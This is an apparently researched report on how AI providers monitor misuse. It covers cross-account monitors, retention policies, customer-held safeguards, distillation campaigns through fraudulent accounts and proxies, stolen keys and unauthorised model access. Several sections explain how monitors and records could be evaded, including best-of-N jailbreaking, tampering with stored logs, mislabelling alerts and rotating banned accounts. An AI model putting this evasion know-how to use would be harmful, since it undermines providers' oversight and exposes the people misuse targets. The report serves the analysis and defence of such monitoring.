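The monitor that worked across accounts also disrupted honest users less. To catch 85% of campaigns at the higher traffic level, it had to interrupt 4.30% of harmless conversations, while the standard monitor had to interrupt 9.01%. The cross-account monitor also caught campaigns about 30% earlier and added almost no delay for roughly 99% of traffic.

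These are useful gains, but about a third of the campaigns in the table's last row still got through. A false positive rate of 1.47% means roughly 400 interruptions in 27,200 harmless conversations. Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large, and a commercial service probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. Their campaigns were security exercises, so the percentages are not estimates of the share of real attacks a provider would catch.

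The same team then had six people try to defeat the monitor over two months. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions. Within a single conversation, extra length improved detection only up to a point. A provider that monitors each conversation separately would therefore miss much of the benefit of a longer history.

Linking requests by account is simpler than searching for similar requests across a whole service, but it depends on knowing which accounts belong together. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, assumes a stable identifier such as an account and acknowledges that a determined attacker may use more than one. Its main real-world example is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted partly by identifying and banning the accounts involved. This suggests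 that account-level enforcement can work against capable attackers, but one detected campaign can't show how many went undetected.

Copying a model through distillation takes many requests, so it should be easier to detect by examining requests together than one at a time. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) tests whether a batch of requests differs statistically from normal traffic. Across 14 pairings of attack and normal traffic, the detector flagged every batch made up entirely of the attacker's requests and 0.3% of the harmless batches. But if the copying happens through a busy application, the attacker's requests may be only a small part of each batch, which makes the difference harder to detect.

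A provider that sees the whole history must still decide when to step in. For *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. In each harmful transcript, they marked a window from when the agent first committed to something harmful to when it carried out the overall goal. An alarm before the window interrupts work that is still harmless, and an alarm after it is too late to prevent the harm.

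When a user had spread a harmful goal over one conversation, the monitors that judged the agent's actions separated harmful from harmless transcripts well, scoring 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But all the monitors were poor at raising the first alarm inside the window. Pramod and colleagues used a language model to write the agents' replies and simulate their tools, so real traffic may be easier or harder to monitor. The result suggests that stored records may help a provider more in deciding whether to close an account than in stopping an attack in progress.

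### Could cloud platforms do the monitoring?

If requests pass through a cloud platform where the model provider can't see them, the platform could watch for misuse instead. AWS already does some of this for Fable 5. Goemans and colleagues examine ways this might work more generally and find problems with each.

A platform could check who its customers are, but critics consider these checks incompatible with privacy rules. It could also scan content, and keep and inspect logs only when a very accurate classifier flags a specific danger, such as work on a pathogen. That might suit customers who use a model the platform hosts. Customers who do highly confidential work, or who rent machines to run a model themselves, might need better confidential computing, which uses hardware that processes data without exposing it to the machine's owner. Even then, Goemans and colleagues question whether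 monitoring on the necessary scale would be legal or commercially viable.

The third version flags unusual amounts of computation without examining content. It could reveal misuse that needs a lot of computing, such as a large search for software flaws, but only if heavy use stays rare enough to stand out.

Goemans and colleagues think the methods look most promising when combined. A content alert that coincides with a surge in computing might justify inspecting the logs, unless the activity fits the legitimate purpose of a verified customer. That exception is reasonable, but it would cover much of what the security firm does. Surges of attack-related work are normal for penetration testers, so an employee who used the model to attack a network that wasn't a client's might look like a colleague working for a large client.

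The paper makes an argument without testing a working system, and it describes the feasibility of cloud monitoring as largely uninvestigated. One difficulty it lists is coordination between cloud companies. If a customer used two platforms, each would see only part of the customer's activity, even if it monitored its own traffic perfectly.

### Blind spots by chance and by choice

Two providers could each miss half of a customer's use and yet differ greatly in what they can detect. Suppose one keeps a random half of the security firm's requests. Nobody at the firm knows which half, so an employee who attacks strangers' networks every week will probably leave evidence in it eventually. The provider can also estimate how common such requests are, because a random half is representative of the rest.

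Under OpenAI's arrangement where only software examines the logs, the company may similarly keep flagged content and a sample of requests for automated review. If it draws the sample at random, customers can't arrange their work to avoid it.

Some providers let customers choose which part of their use to keep out of the logs. Customers approved by OpenAI can set Zero Data Retention or Modified Abuse Monitoring for a whole organisation or for individual projects. AWS customers can set retention by region and, on one of its two interfaces, by project. A firm might have an honest reason to use these settings, such as keeping one client's medical records out of the logs, but a dishonest firm could use them to avoid leaving a record of particular activities.

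When a firm diverts a model to uses the provider can't monitor, the hundredth diversion is as hard to detect as the first. The provider's logs can also mislead it, because a year of clean logs may show only that the firm behaved well where it knew the provider was keeping records.

The choice to hide content is still weak evidence of bad intent. Anthropic found that many customers, especially in regulated industries, had trouble using models that required data retention. If a provider treated zero data retention (ZDR) as suspicious, many of the customers it suspected would be banks and hospitals.

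It also matters who chooses what to hide from the provider. An employee usually can't change the firm's retention settings and may not know what they are. If the firm hides some projects for privacy, the blind spot is close to random for an employee who doesn't know which projects are hidden. An owner who wants to break the terms knows what is hidden and can change it.

A provider can limit customers' control over whether their use is recorded without examining every request. For Fable 5, AWS refuses requests from accounts that do not allow retention and review, unless they have been approved for an exemption. A customer who has no exemption and wants to leave no record has to use another model.

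## What happened when providers made monitoring a condition of access?

Until June 2026, an eligible company could use any generally available Claude model under zero data retention (ZDR), meaning Anthropic kept no copy of the company's prompts or answers. On 9 June, Anthropic ruled out ZDR for two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both are versions of the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology and is open to all commercial customers, while Mythos is for approved partners only. Under Anthropic's published policy, prompts and answers from either model are kept for 30 days on every platform that offers them.

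The rule covers what Anthropic calls "Covered Models", which are much more capable than earlier models and would do more harm if misused. By 24 November, Anthropic had listed six models: versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos.

Nothing changed for individual subscribers, because Anthropic already kept their conversations. The rule affected organisations that had ZDR, whether they used Anthropic's models directly or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. A company on Anthropic's own platform could turn on retention in one workspace to use Fable there, and could still keep ZDR in other workspaces that ran older models.

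Anthropic's stated reason was that some attacks become visible only across many requests. One of its examples is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. If the provider discards each version after checking it, each one looks like an isolated odd request.

Anthropic also pointed to espionage and data extortion. It later described an attack on roughly 50 organisations in its September threat report, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). In that attack, an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Longer records would make such a campaign easier to recognise, but the case doesn't show that a 30-day log would have stopped it.

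The company predicted that the policy would be unpopular and "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)", according to a company report quoted in Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*.

### What customers objected to

CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because storing proprietary data would break privacy rules, including the EU's data protection law. That claim is probably too sweeping, because retention can evidently be compatible with strict privacy duties, at least in American healthcare. Anthropic lets some customers with American health-privacy contracts use Covered Models in certain configurations, and OpenAI accepts patient data under some arrangements in which it retains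 content.

The complaints that Anthropic itself describes are more about administrative work and control over who reviews flagged material. A company that lets another firm hold its sensitive data has to notify its own customers, update contracts and satisfy internal rules on storage and auditing. Many customers also wanted their own staff to review anything the software flagged. Rules limit who may read a law firm's privileged papers or a drug company's safety reports, and these customers already have staff with the right training and clearance.

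Anthropic reports that the companies it consulted generally understood why longer records help safety. Their main demand was to keep the records themselves. These companies were willing to spend time designing an alternative, so they may have been more sympathetic than customers who went elsewhere.

### How Amazon enforces the condition

Amazon's Bedrock service enforces the condition in software. Each customer chooses a retention mode, and each model has a list of the modes it accepts. AWS ranks four modes from least to most permissive in its October documentation for its European cloud. A request fails if the customer's mode ranks below the model's minimum.

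| Mode | What the customer allows | Request to Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| `none` | AWS stores nothing | Fails |
| `default` | AWS may keep data if the model's own policy calls for it | Fails |
| `aws_review` | AWS may keep the data and have its staff read it | Succeeds |
| `provider_data_share` | An older permission to share data with the model provider, which AWS does not currently use | Succeeds |

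A fifth setting, `inherit`, has no rank and means that a broader level determines the mode. Bedrock checks the project, then the account, then the model's default, and applies the first mode that isn't `inherit`.

Suppose the security firm sets its account to `none` and creates one project with `aws_review`. Requests to Fable from that project succeed. A request to Fable from a project set to `inherit` takes the account's `none` setting and fails. If a tester uses the `aws_review` project to call Claude Opus 4.8, AWS still keeps nothing, because the mode only permits retention and Opus 4.8 doesn't require it.

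A company can also stop its staff from choosing a more permissive mode. If a bank locks all its accounts to `none`, its developers can't use Fable on Bedrock without an exemption, so whoever sets the bank's data policy decides whether they get access.

This check doesn't rely on the customer's honesty, since a request without the required permission gets no answer. It ensures that AWS has a record, but not that anyone will examine it. Anthropic decides which accounts may use its models without retention, and AWS then adds `none` to the modes that the model accepts from those accounts.

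The condition changed after Fable 5 came out. AWS's June documentation listed `provider_data_share` as the only mode that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 accepted. Customers who chose it instructed AWS to share their prompts and answers with Anthropic for up to 30 days. By October, AWS had added `aws_review`, a mode in which Anthropic did not receive the content. Customers who had agreed to sharing in June didn't need to change their setting, because it still met the requirement.

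The October version removes an outside company from the arrangement for a bank that already trusts Amazon with its data, but it also prevents Anthropic from comparing a Bedrock customer's requests with related activity on its own platform. If a thief used one stolen account on Bedrock and another on Anthropic's platform, Anthropic would have the text only from the account on its own platform.

Even under the June arrangement, Anthropic did not receive some useful text. When a safety classifier declined a request to Fable, the customer could have Opus 4.8 answer it instead. The rules for Opus applied to that answer, so Anthropic could see that its safeguards had blocked the request, but AWS did not share the answer with it.

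### Two designs that leave the records with the customer

OpenAI chose to keep offering zero data retention for its most capable models. On 19 August, it previewed Private Safety Processing, which extends its automatic checks from single interactions to groups of related ones. On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Both are forms of customer-held monitoring, in which automated misuse detection runs on records that the customer stores or whose encryption keys the customer controls.

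Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* presents Anthropic's change as a response to unhappy customers and OpenAI's rival offer. The order of events fits that explanation, but Anthropic developed its design with more than 100 customers, which it could hardly have done in thirteen days. Anthropic was probably already working on the design, though OpenAI's preview may have hurried the announcement.

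The table compares the designs as the companies described them between August and November.

| | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Who stores the records | The customer, or OpenAI in another version | The customer, in its own cloud storage |
| Who holds the keys | The customer, in the August preview | The customer |
| What the software examines | Single interactions, then related ones together | Single requests, then patterns across a rolling window of traffic |
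| Who receives the alert | The customer in full; OpenAI gets the category and severity | The customer gets a case file; Anthropic gets an alert without the text |
| Who reviews the conversation | The customer, which may share it with OpenAI | The customer's security team, which reports back to Anthropic |
| Who can act | The customer against its users; OpenAI against the account | The customer decides how to respond; Anthropic still controls who may use the model |

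In the version of Anthropic's design now available, the service answers a request, moves the prompt and answer to the customer's storage, and deletes its temporary copy. Software then searches the stored records for signs of a sophisticated attack, in what Metz describes as occasional 15-minute scans. Help Net Security reports that on Bedrock and Google's cloud, the cloud company runs the safeguards and the data never leaves its environment.

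When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case". According to Abdullahi's *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, this includes the type of harm, the status of the case and the identification numbers of the flagged conversations. The case contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security team uses the numbers to find the conversations in its own storage, investigates, and tells Anthropic the result.

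When the customer holds the encryption keys, people at Anthropic and the cloud company can't read the records. But the software that searches for suspicious requests has to read them, so the customer must let it use the keys. Withdrawing that permission would presumably stop the scans.

Anthropic's September announcement mentioned only alerts to the customer, so Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* told security managers that they would have to staff the alert queue themselves. In November, Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told Metz that Anthropic would also get an alert, but without access to the related data. Without that alert, a dishonest customer could hide a problem from Anthropic by not reporting it.

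OpenAI also has a version in which it stores the records itself, called Private Retention with Private Safety Processing in its November documentation. In its August preview, OpenAI promised that customers would control the keys to records on its infrastructure, but its November description of these encrypted logs doesn't specify who holds the keys.

Under this version, OpenAI may keep only a sample of unflagged requests, which can make patterns harder to find. If it kept a random tenth of them, it would have a 1% chance (0.1 × 0.1) of holding both halves of a two-request plan. Sampling whole sessions would work better for plans that unfold within a session, but OpenAI does not describe how it chooses the sample.

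*OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (CBINEWS, 2026) quotes the industry analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, who considered OpenAI's design workable when it appeared because security teams have long relied on signals derived from data. He saw verification as the difficulty. He also pointed out that zero data retention (ZDR) moves the burden of investigation to the customer.

### How far the designs have come

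In August, The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that the technical details were not yet public. OpenAI planned to begin the rollout and publish a white paper in September. By November, OpenAI's documentation offered zero data retention with Private Safety Processing to customers with their own storage, referring them to a guide for the set-up requirements and citing the white paper. OpenAI has therefore moved beyond the preview, but the documentation doesn't show how many customers use the system.

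OpenAI is also testing private inference, which would hide prompts and answers from the company while its technology processes them. Metz reports that private inference is still in early (alpha) testing.

Anthropic opened its system to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) also describes it as a public beta. Abdullahi reports that Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe evaluated the system before the release. Customers can use it through Anthropic's platform, Amazon and Google, but not yet through Microsoft's Foundry.

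The Stack reported in September that Anthropic still required customers to store data its systems could monitor, but let them keep it in their own cloud. This was more accurate than CX Today's headline, which implied that Anthropic had dropped the retention requirement. On 24 November, Anthropic's policy page still listed a default minimum retention period of 30 days for Covered Models.

A temporary exception also lets eligible customers use the Fable models under full ZDR for their own internal business applications until they move to the new safeguards. The exception does not cover Mythos, and Anthropic can change or withdraw it, including in response to misuse.

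For almost twelve weeks, from 1 September until the beta on 23 November, customers with this exception could use Fable without any monitoring of stored conversations. Anthropic allowed this even though it had argued in June that checking requests one at a time was not enough, and had repeated this when it announced the exception. It evidently judged the risk acceptable for selected customers, or at least preferable to losing them.

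OpenAI has reserved the right to end ZDR for particular approved customers on particular models, after notifying them in writing, and to keep their content in the encrypted logs described above. This is separate from Safety Retention, OpenAI's name for its power, described earlier, to keep and review flagged content when severe misuse is a concern.

### A thief steals the firm's key

If a criminal copies one of the security firm's access keys and uses it to attack a hospital, the firm and the provider both want to find the thief quickly.

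Customer-held monitoring suits this situation. Anthropic's software looks for signs of stolen or leaked credentials in traffic over time, so it may detect that the key is being used for a different kind of work. The firm can then check who was on duty and whether the hospital is a client. Anthropic could not check either from the conversations alone, even under the June rule. Once the firm knows that the requests weren't its own, it can cancel the key.

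The result depends on someone at the firm reading the alert. A large bank may have people watching for alerts all night, but a six-person firm may not see one until Monday. Each of the two providers also gets its own signal and could suspend the key in the meantime. However, that signal would look much like one from the firm's ordinary work, so suspending the account every time would often interrupt legitimate tests.

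A thief who has only the access key probably can't change the stored records, because a key for sending requests doesn't normally allow editing the firm's storage. If he has also broken into the firm's cloud account, he may be able to delete the evidence or the case file, leaving the provider's separate alert as the only sign of the attack.

An attack is harder to detect when a thief has keys from five companies and sends part of the attack through each. In the experiment described earlier, Brown and colleagues found that comparing activity across accounts catches more campaigns. But under customer-held storage, the five parts sit in separate stores, each secured by a different customer's keys. Anthropic claims that its design allows monitoring across accounts, and OpenAI lists coordination between accounts among the risks that make longer context necessary. Neither company explains in its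 announcement whether the software can compare records that different customers hold. If it can't, the provider could still compare alerts, but only if the separate parts were suspicious enough to trigger them.

### An employee goes behind the firm's back

Suppose one of the firm's own testers uses the model on a company that never hired the firm. His login is genuine and his requests resemble his normal work, but the monitor can't see whether the target consented.

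The firm has that fact in its client list. If the software flags the conversation, a colleague can compare the target with the firm's contracts in a few minutes. The provider would have had to ask for those contracts, which the firm might have been reluctant to share. For this kind of diversion, review by the customer can be better than review by the provider, as long as the reviewer is independent of the employee.

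That is difficult in a small company, where the tester might receive the alerts himself or have administrator rights over the storage. One person could review alerts, another manage the storage, and a third keep a copy of the access logs, but a firm of six may not have people to spare. Large companies can separate these jobs more easily, and many already monitor their own staff for misconduct.

Another problem is that honest penetration testing could produce most of the firm's alerts. After weeks of checking conversations that turn out to be paid work, a reviewer may start closing cases without looking up the client. The firm could give the software its client list to suppress alerts about known targets, but then an employee who can edit the list could hide an attack by adding the target's name.

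A manager who finds the diversion may want to deal with it quietly. Under both designs, the provider already knows that an alert occurred, so the manager can't pretend there was nothing to investigate. Under Anthropic's design, the customer also reports the result of its review. But the manager can still falsely report that the diversion was an authorised test, and the provider has no text to contradict him.

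### The owner breaks the terms

In the last case, the firm's owner sells attacks on strangers' networks and reviews the alerts herself. Suppose the firm's honest work causes 20 alerts a month and her crimes add one. The provider sees 21 alerts of a kind it expects from penetration testers. She marks the extra one as an authorised test. An honest owner would mark a real authorised test the same way, so the provider learns almost nothing from her report about whether she is honest.

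The same alert would be more informative about a company that has access only to look for flaws in its own software, because repeated signs of attacks on outside networks would contradict its stated purpose. Category and severity might be enough to justify suspending the company. Alerts without text are least useful for customers whose approved work resembles the misuse, and those customers have the strongest reason to want a model with fewer restrictions.

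Under the June rule, an approved reviewer could read a flagged conversation, find the name of the target, and ask that company whether it had hired the firm. If an alert contains only a category, the provider doesn't know which company to ask. The ability to make this check is the most important thing a provider loses when it can no longer read the text.

The provider can ask the owner for the conversation. OpenAI describes this kind of sharing as the customer's choice, although a provider could treat a refusal as grounds for suspicion. An owner who agrees may still send an altered conversation, or an unaltered one from another job.

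She could also tamper with the records before the software reads them. Anthropic's service delivers each record to the firm's storage, but the firm controls access to that storage and configures its audit logs. Unless something prevents changes, the owner could delete a conversation or replace the target's name with a client's, and the software would then scan the altered records. If the live classifiers had let the original request through, the provider might never learn of it.

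Missing records should be fairly easy to detect. Providers count requests for billing, so if the firm paid for 1,000 requests and the storage contains 940, 60 records are missing. The provider could detect rewritten records by keeping a hash of each conversation, a short code calculated from the text. Almost any change to the text produces a different code, so the software could find an altered record without the provider keeping the conversation. The storage could also block all changes for 30 days. The August and September announcements don't describe any of these measures.

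Tetali discusses a related tool, remote attestation, which lets one computer prove to another which program it is running. It could assure the provider that the right scanning software had run unmodified. Attestation alone would not show that the records given to that software were complete and unaltered, but a hash of each record would help.

If the software does raise an alert, the owner can still delete the conversation before anyone asks for it. But the provider still has the alert, and the rules still require customers to keep their records for 30 days. If the provider asked for a flagged conversation within that time and the customer couldn't produce it, the provider could treat that as a breach without having to prove that anyone was attacked. The contract would have to give the provider, or an independent auditor, the right to see selected records.

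The version in which OpenAI stores the logs on its own infrastructure is better protected against this kind of customer, because the owner can't rewrite logs in a system she doesn't administer. If she controls the key, she may be able to make the logs unreadable, but OpenAI would notice that its software could no longer open them. But many regulated companies wanted the records in their own environment, so a provider could lose some honest customers by choosing this version to guard against a few dishonest ones.

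## How is access diverted, and how much of it is found?

Unlike the dishonest owner in the last example, the people responsible for the largest recorded cases of diversion had no approval to lose. They worked for companies that the provider refuses to serve, and they gained access through accounts opened under false identities.

### The February 2026 disclosure

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) describes the best-documented case. Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of training their own models on Claude's answers. It attributed to them more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer), made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so none of the three could have opened an account honestly.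 The accusation therefore covers diversion of both access and outputs.

| Company | Exchanges | Main abilities it wanted | What linked the traffic to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading other answers | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Using tools, coding, data analysis | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
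| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, using tools | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

Metadata is information about a request other than its text, such as when it arrived and from which network. MiniMax accounted for nearly four-fifths of the exchanges, while DeepSeek, probably the best known of the three companies, accounted for about 1%.

To get around the ban on Chinese customers, the companies used commercial proxy services, which resell access to Claude and other models. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Such networks spread their requests across Anthropic's own service and third-party cloud platforms, and they replace each account that Anthropic bans with a new one.

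### What gave the campaigns away

Few of the requests would have looked suspicious on their own. In Anthropic's example, a prompt asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Many honest customers write prompts like that, but Anthropic received variations of this one tens of thousands of times, from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

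The accounts also shared features that separate customers normally wouldn't. In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic noticed common payment methods, identical patterns of use and synchronised timing. Other companies in the industry had seen the same actors on their own platforms, and in some cases their reports supported Anthropic's conclusions.

Much of this evidence would survive zero data retention (ZDR), which leaves billing and timing records in place. Showing that thousands of accounts were working on the same narrow task would be harder, unless software had recorded something about each request before the text was discarded.

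Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Honest customers also rush to try new models, so the switch is weak evidence by itself, but it is stronger when combined with the metadata.

After the discovery, Anthropic built classifiers to detect distillation and tools to detect coordination among large numbers of accounts. It began sharing technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud companies and authorities, and started working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers.

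It also tightened verification for educational accounts, start-ups and security research programmes, which it called the routes people most often exploit to set up fraudulent accounts. Programmes like Daybreak, which offer special terms to security researchers, give other people a reason to pose as them, and the provider then depends on its identity checks to tell them apart.

### Can anyone confirm the accusation?

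Anthropic made the attribution itself and expressed high confidence in it. It published totals and descriptions but not the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the metadata that supposedly led to particular employees. Babu reports in *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* that the three companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment. TechInformed had found no public reply from any of them when it published its own account.

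Anthropic had a political interest in the story. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) notes that the company has consistently supported export restrictions to slow China's progress in AI. Liu's *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?* (2026) reports that Anthropic used the disclosure to argue that those restrictions work, because the Chinese companies' rapid progress had depended partly on American models. OpenAI had made similar allegations against DeepSeek and others in a memo to a congressional committee earlier the same month. Similar evidence from two competitors is more convincing than evidence from one, but both would gain if the government acted against their Chinese rivals.

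The closest thing to an outside assessment is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which the NSA, CISA and FBI published in September. The three American agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and judged that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

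Intelligence agencies have sources that a company lacks, so their agreement is some further evidence. It is weaker evidence if they relied largely on what Anthropic and OpenAI had told them, and the American government is not neutral in this rivalry. The advisory also lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, which is puzzling because OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. DeepSeek might have used it for a later version of V3, but not for the original R1.

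China's Ministry of Commerce has rejected the accusations. Its first direct reply concerned Kimi K3, a model that Moonshot released in July 2026. The ministry claimed that Chinese companies have not distilled American models and that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to a summary published with *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. After the September advisory, the ministry called the allegations groundless and accused Washington of a double standard, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times.

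Anthropic accepts that distillation is a legitimate method and that developers routinely use it on their own models. Its complaint is that companies it had excluded used false accounts to distill its models, so the claim that distillation is common doesn't answer the accusation. The charge of a double standard is stronger. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. That may affect how much sympathy Anthropic deserves, but not whether the 24,000 accounts were fraudulent.

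### Later disclosures and larger numbers

In June, Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* that Anthropic told American senators about 25,000 fake accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June. Anthropic did so in a letter to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee before a hearing on AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*.

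Alibaba had not responded to the Global Times's request for comment. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) instead quoted Tian Feng, who called the accusation an attempt to hold back Chinese technology. Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, a Chinese AI company that Anthropic accused of distillation three months later.

That accusation was part of Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which described distillation by seven Chinese companies since February and gave counts for five. The daily averages in the table are calculated from those counts.

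| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges attributed | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

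The other two companies were MiniMax and SenseTime. Five of the seven also appear in the agencies' advisory, which adds StepFun but leaves out Xiaomi and SenseTime.

The periods differ so much that the totals are a poor way to rank the companies. Moonshot's total is almost twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek sent more than three times as many requests a day. Anthropic also found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi passing through some of the accounts that Alibaba used. When several companies share a proxy network, the provider may correctly identify the traffic as illicit but attribute some of it to the wrong company.

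The figures for Alibaba also show how much a count can change. In September, Anthropic put the campaign's peak at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Even at that rate throughout July, Alibaba would have made about 93 million exchanges. The other 58 million would have to fall in May and June, yet the June letter had reported only 29 million for a period that began in April. Some of the difference may be traffic from late June, after the letter's count ended. The rest would be traffic that Anthropic had not yet noticed or had not yet connected to Alibaba.

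Alibaba had two main pools of accounts for the campaign. When Anthropic banned the first, which held nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind suspicious accounts and act against those accounts together. It can also require users to prove their identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail.

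According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the American agencies also recommend that providers send suspected distillers to a weaker model without telling them. That would make the stolen answers less valuable, but a false positive would be unusually hard to correct. An honest customer switched by mistake may only conclude that the model isn't very good, and so not complain as they could if they lost their account.

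### Unauthorised resale

Proxy services do a lot of business unrelated to distillation. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an academic study of what it calls shadow APIs, traces the market to providers' regional restrictions and to prices set for companies, which many students and individual researchers can't afford. The resellers charge less and ignore the restrictions. Their sales break the providers' terms, but many of the buyers may only want help with something like a research paper.

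As the study's title suggests, some sellers lie about which model they supply. A customer who pays for Claude may be getting a cheaper model, so counting the resellers' customers would overstate how much access to Claude the resellers divert. Researchers can buy from a reseller and test what it delivers, but they would need its records, or those of a provider that had recognised its accounts, to learn how many requests it passes on.

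Anthropic also accuses Moonshot of the opposite deception: forwarding requests from users of its own Kimi models to Claude and presenting Claude's answers as Kimi's. Moonshot passed on almost 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period. One came from a user who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military and wanted to analyse surveillance footage of a single person. Neither that user nor Anthropic had agreed to the arrangement. Anthropic says DeepSeek did something similar. This may partly explain why DeepSeek's numbers rose so steeply after February.

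Resellers can also sell the conversations that pass through them. Anthropic reports that SenseTime bought records of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors, who had obtained them through intermediaries that logged their users' conversations. It also accuses MiniMax of setting up its own resale service through a shell company, apparently to collect such records. In these cases the outputs are diverted, but the requests come from real users with real questions, so a monitor that looks for thousands of repetitive tasks would not flag them.

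A reseller can also hide the diversion of access to another purpose. Anthropic describes a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and used resold access to Claude to play at least 4,700 invented characters. During two weeks in April, these characters talked to at least 25,000 users. The apps had promised these users that they would talk to real people. The instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single exchange revealed that users were paying to talk to invented characters.

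In another case, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request in May for help with a grant application for potentially dangerous virus research at a military institute. The investigation led to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform used a ZDR service to hide the content of the scientists' requests, but its developers also used Claude outside that service to build the platform, and they mentioned their customers in those conversations.

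Anthropic banned the accounts it had found, but the operator returned within days, and the platform's users continued to reach Claude through companies with ZDR. An investigation can depend heavily on a suspect's carelessness. In this case, Anthropic would have had much less evidence if the developers had also done their own work through the ZDR service.

### Stolen keys

Criminals who steal a customer's access key take over an account that has already passed the provider's checks. Anthropic describes a group of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. The group stole one victim's AI access keys from the victim's software suppliers. One member then used a key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

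A thief who steals a key diverts both the access and its purpose, and the customer may have done nothing wrong. If the security firm gave a key to a software supplier, a thief could copy it there without touching the firm's own systems. The firm might then learn of the theft from an unexpected bill or from the provider.

An attacker had somebody else's account for three weeks. That is a long time, but it is only one case, known only because Anthropic eventually found it. Anthropic says proxy services also use stolen keys to supply their customers. The owner of a stolen key may therefore see a mixture of mostly harmless requests from strangers rather than an obvious attack.

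### The Mythos Preview incident

A small group of outsiders reportedly got access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Tech Brew (2026) dates this to 7 April, when Anthropic had approved only about 40 organisations to use the model for defence. Bloomberg broke the story two weeks later, and Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) relays its main claims. The group met in a private online forum and had used the model regularly since getting access, though not for cybersecurity.

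The users reportedly got in with the credentials of a forum member who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors. They gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Anthropic confirmed it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems. It did not confirm the group's account, but said it had no sign of the activity spreading beyond the vendor or affecting Anthropic's own systems. The Next Web reports that the forum was devoted to finding out about unreleased AI models, so curiosity is a plausible motive.

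If the account is accurate, this was a very simple diversion of access, like that of the contractor who borrowed a colleague's login, except that this contractor worked for the provider. Stricter vetting of the 40 organisations would not have prevented it, because the weak point was in the provider's own supply chain. It is unclear from the reports whether Anthropic had noticed anything before Bloomberg asked.

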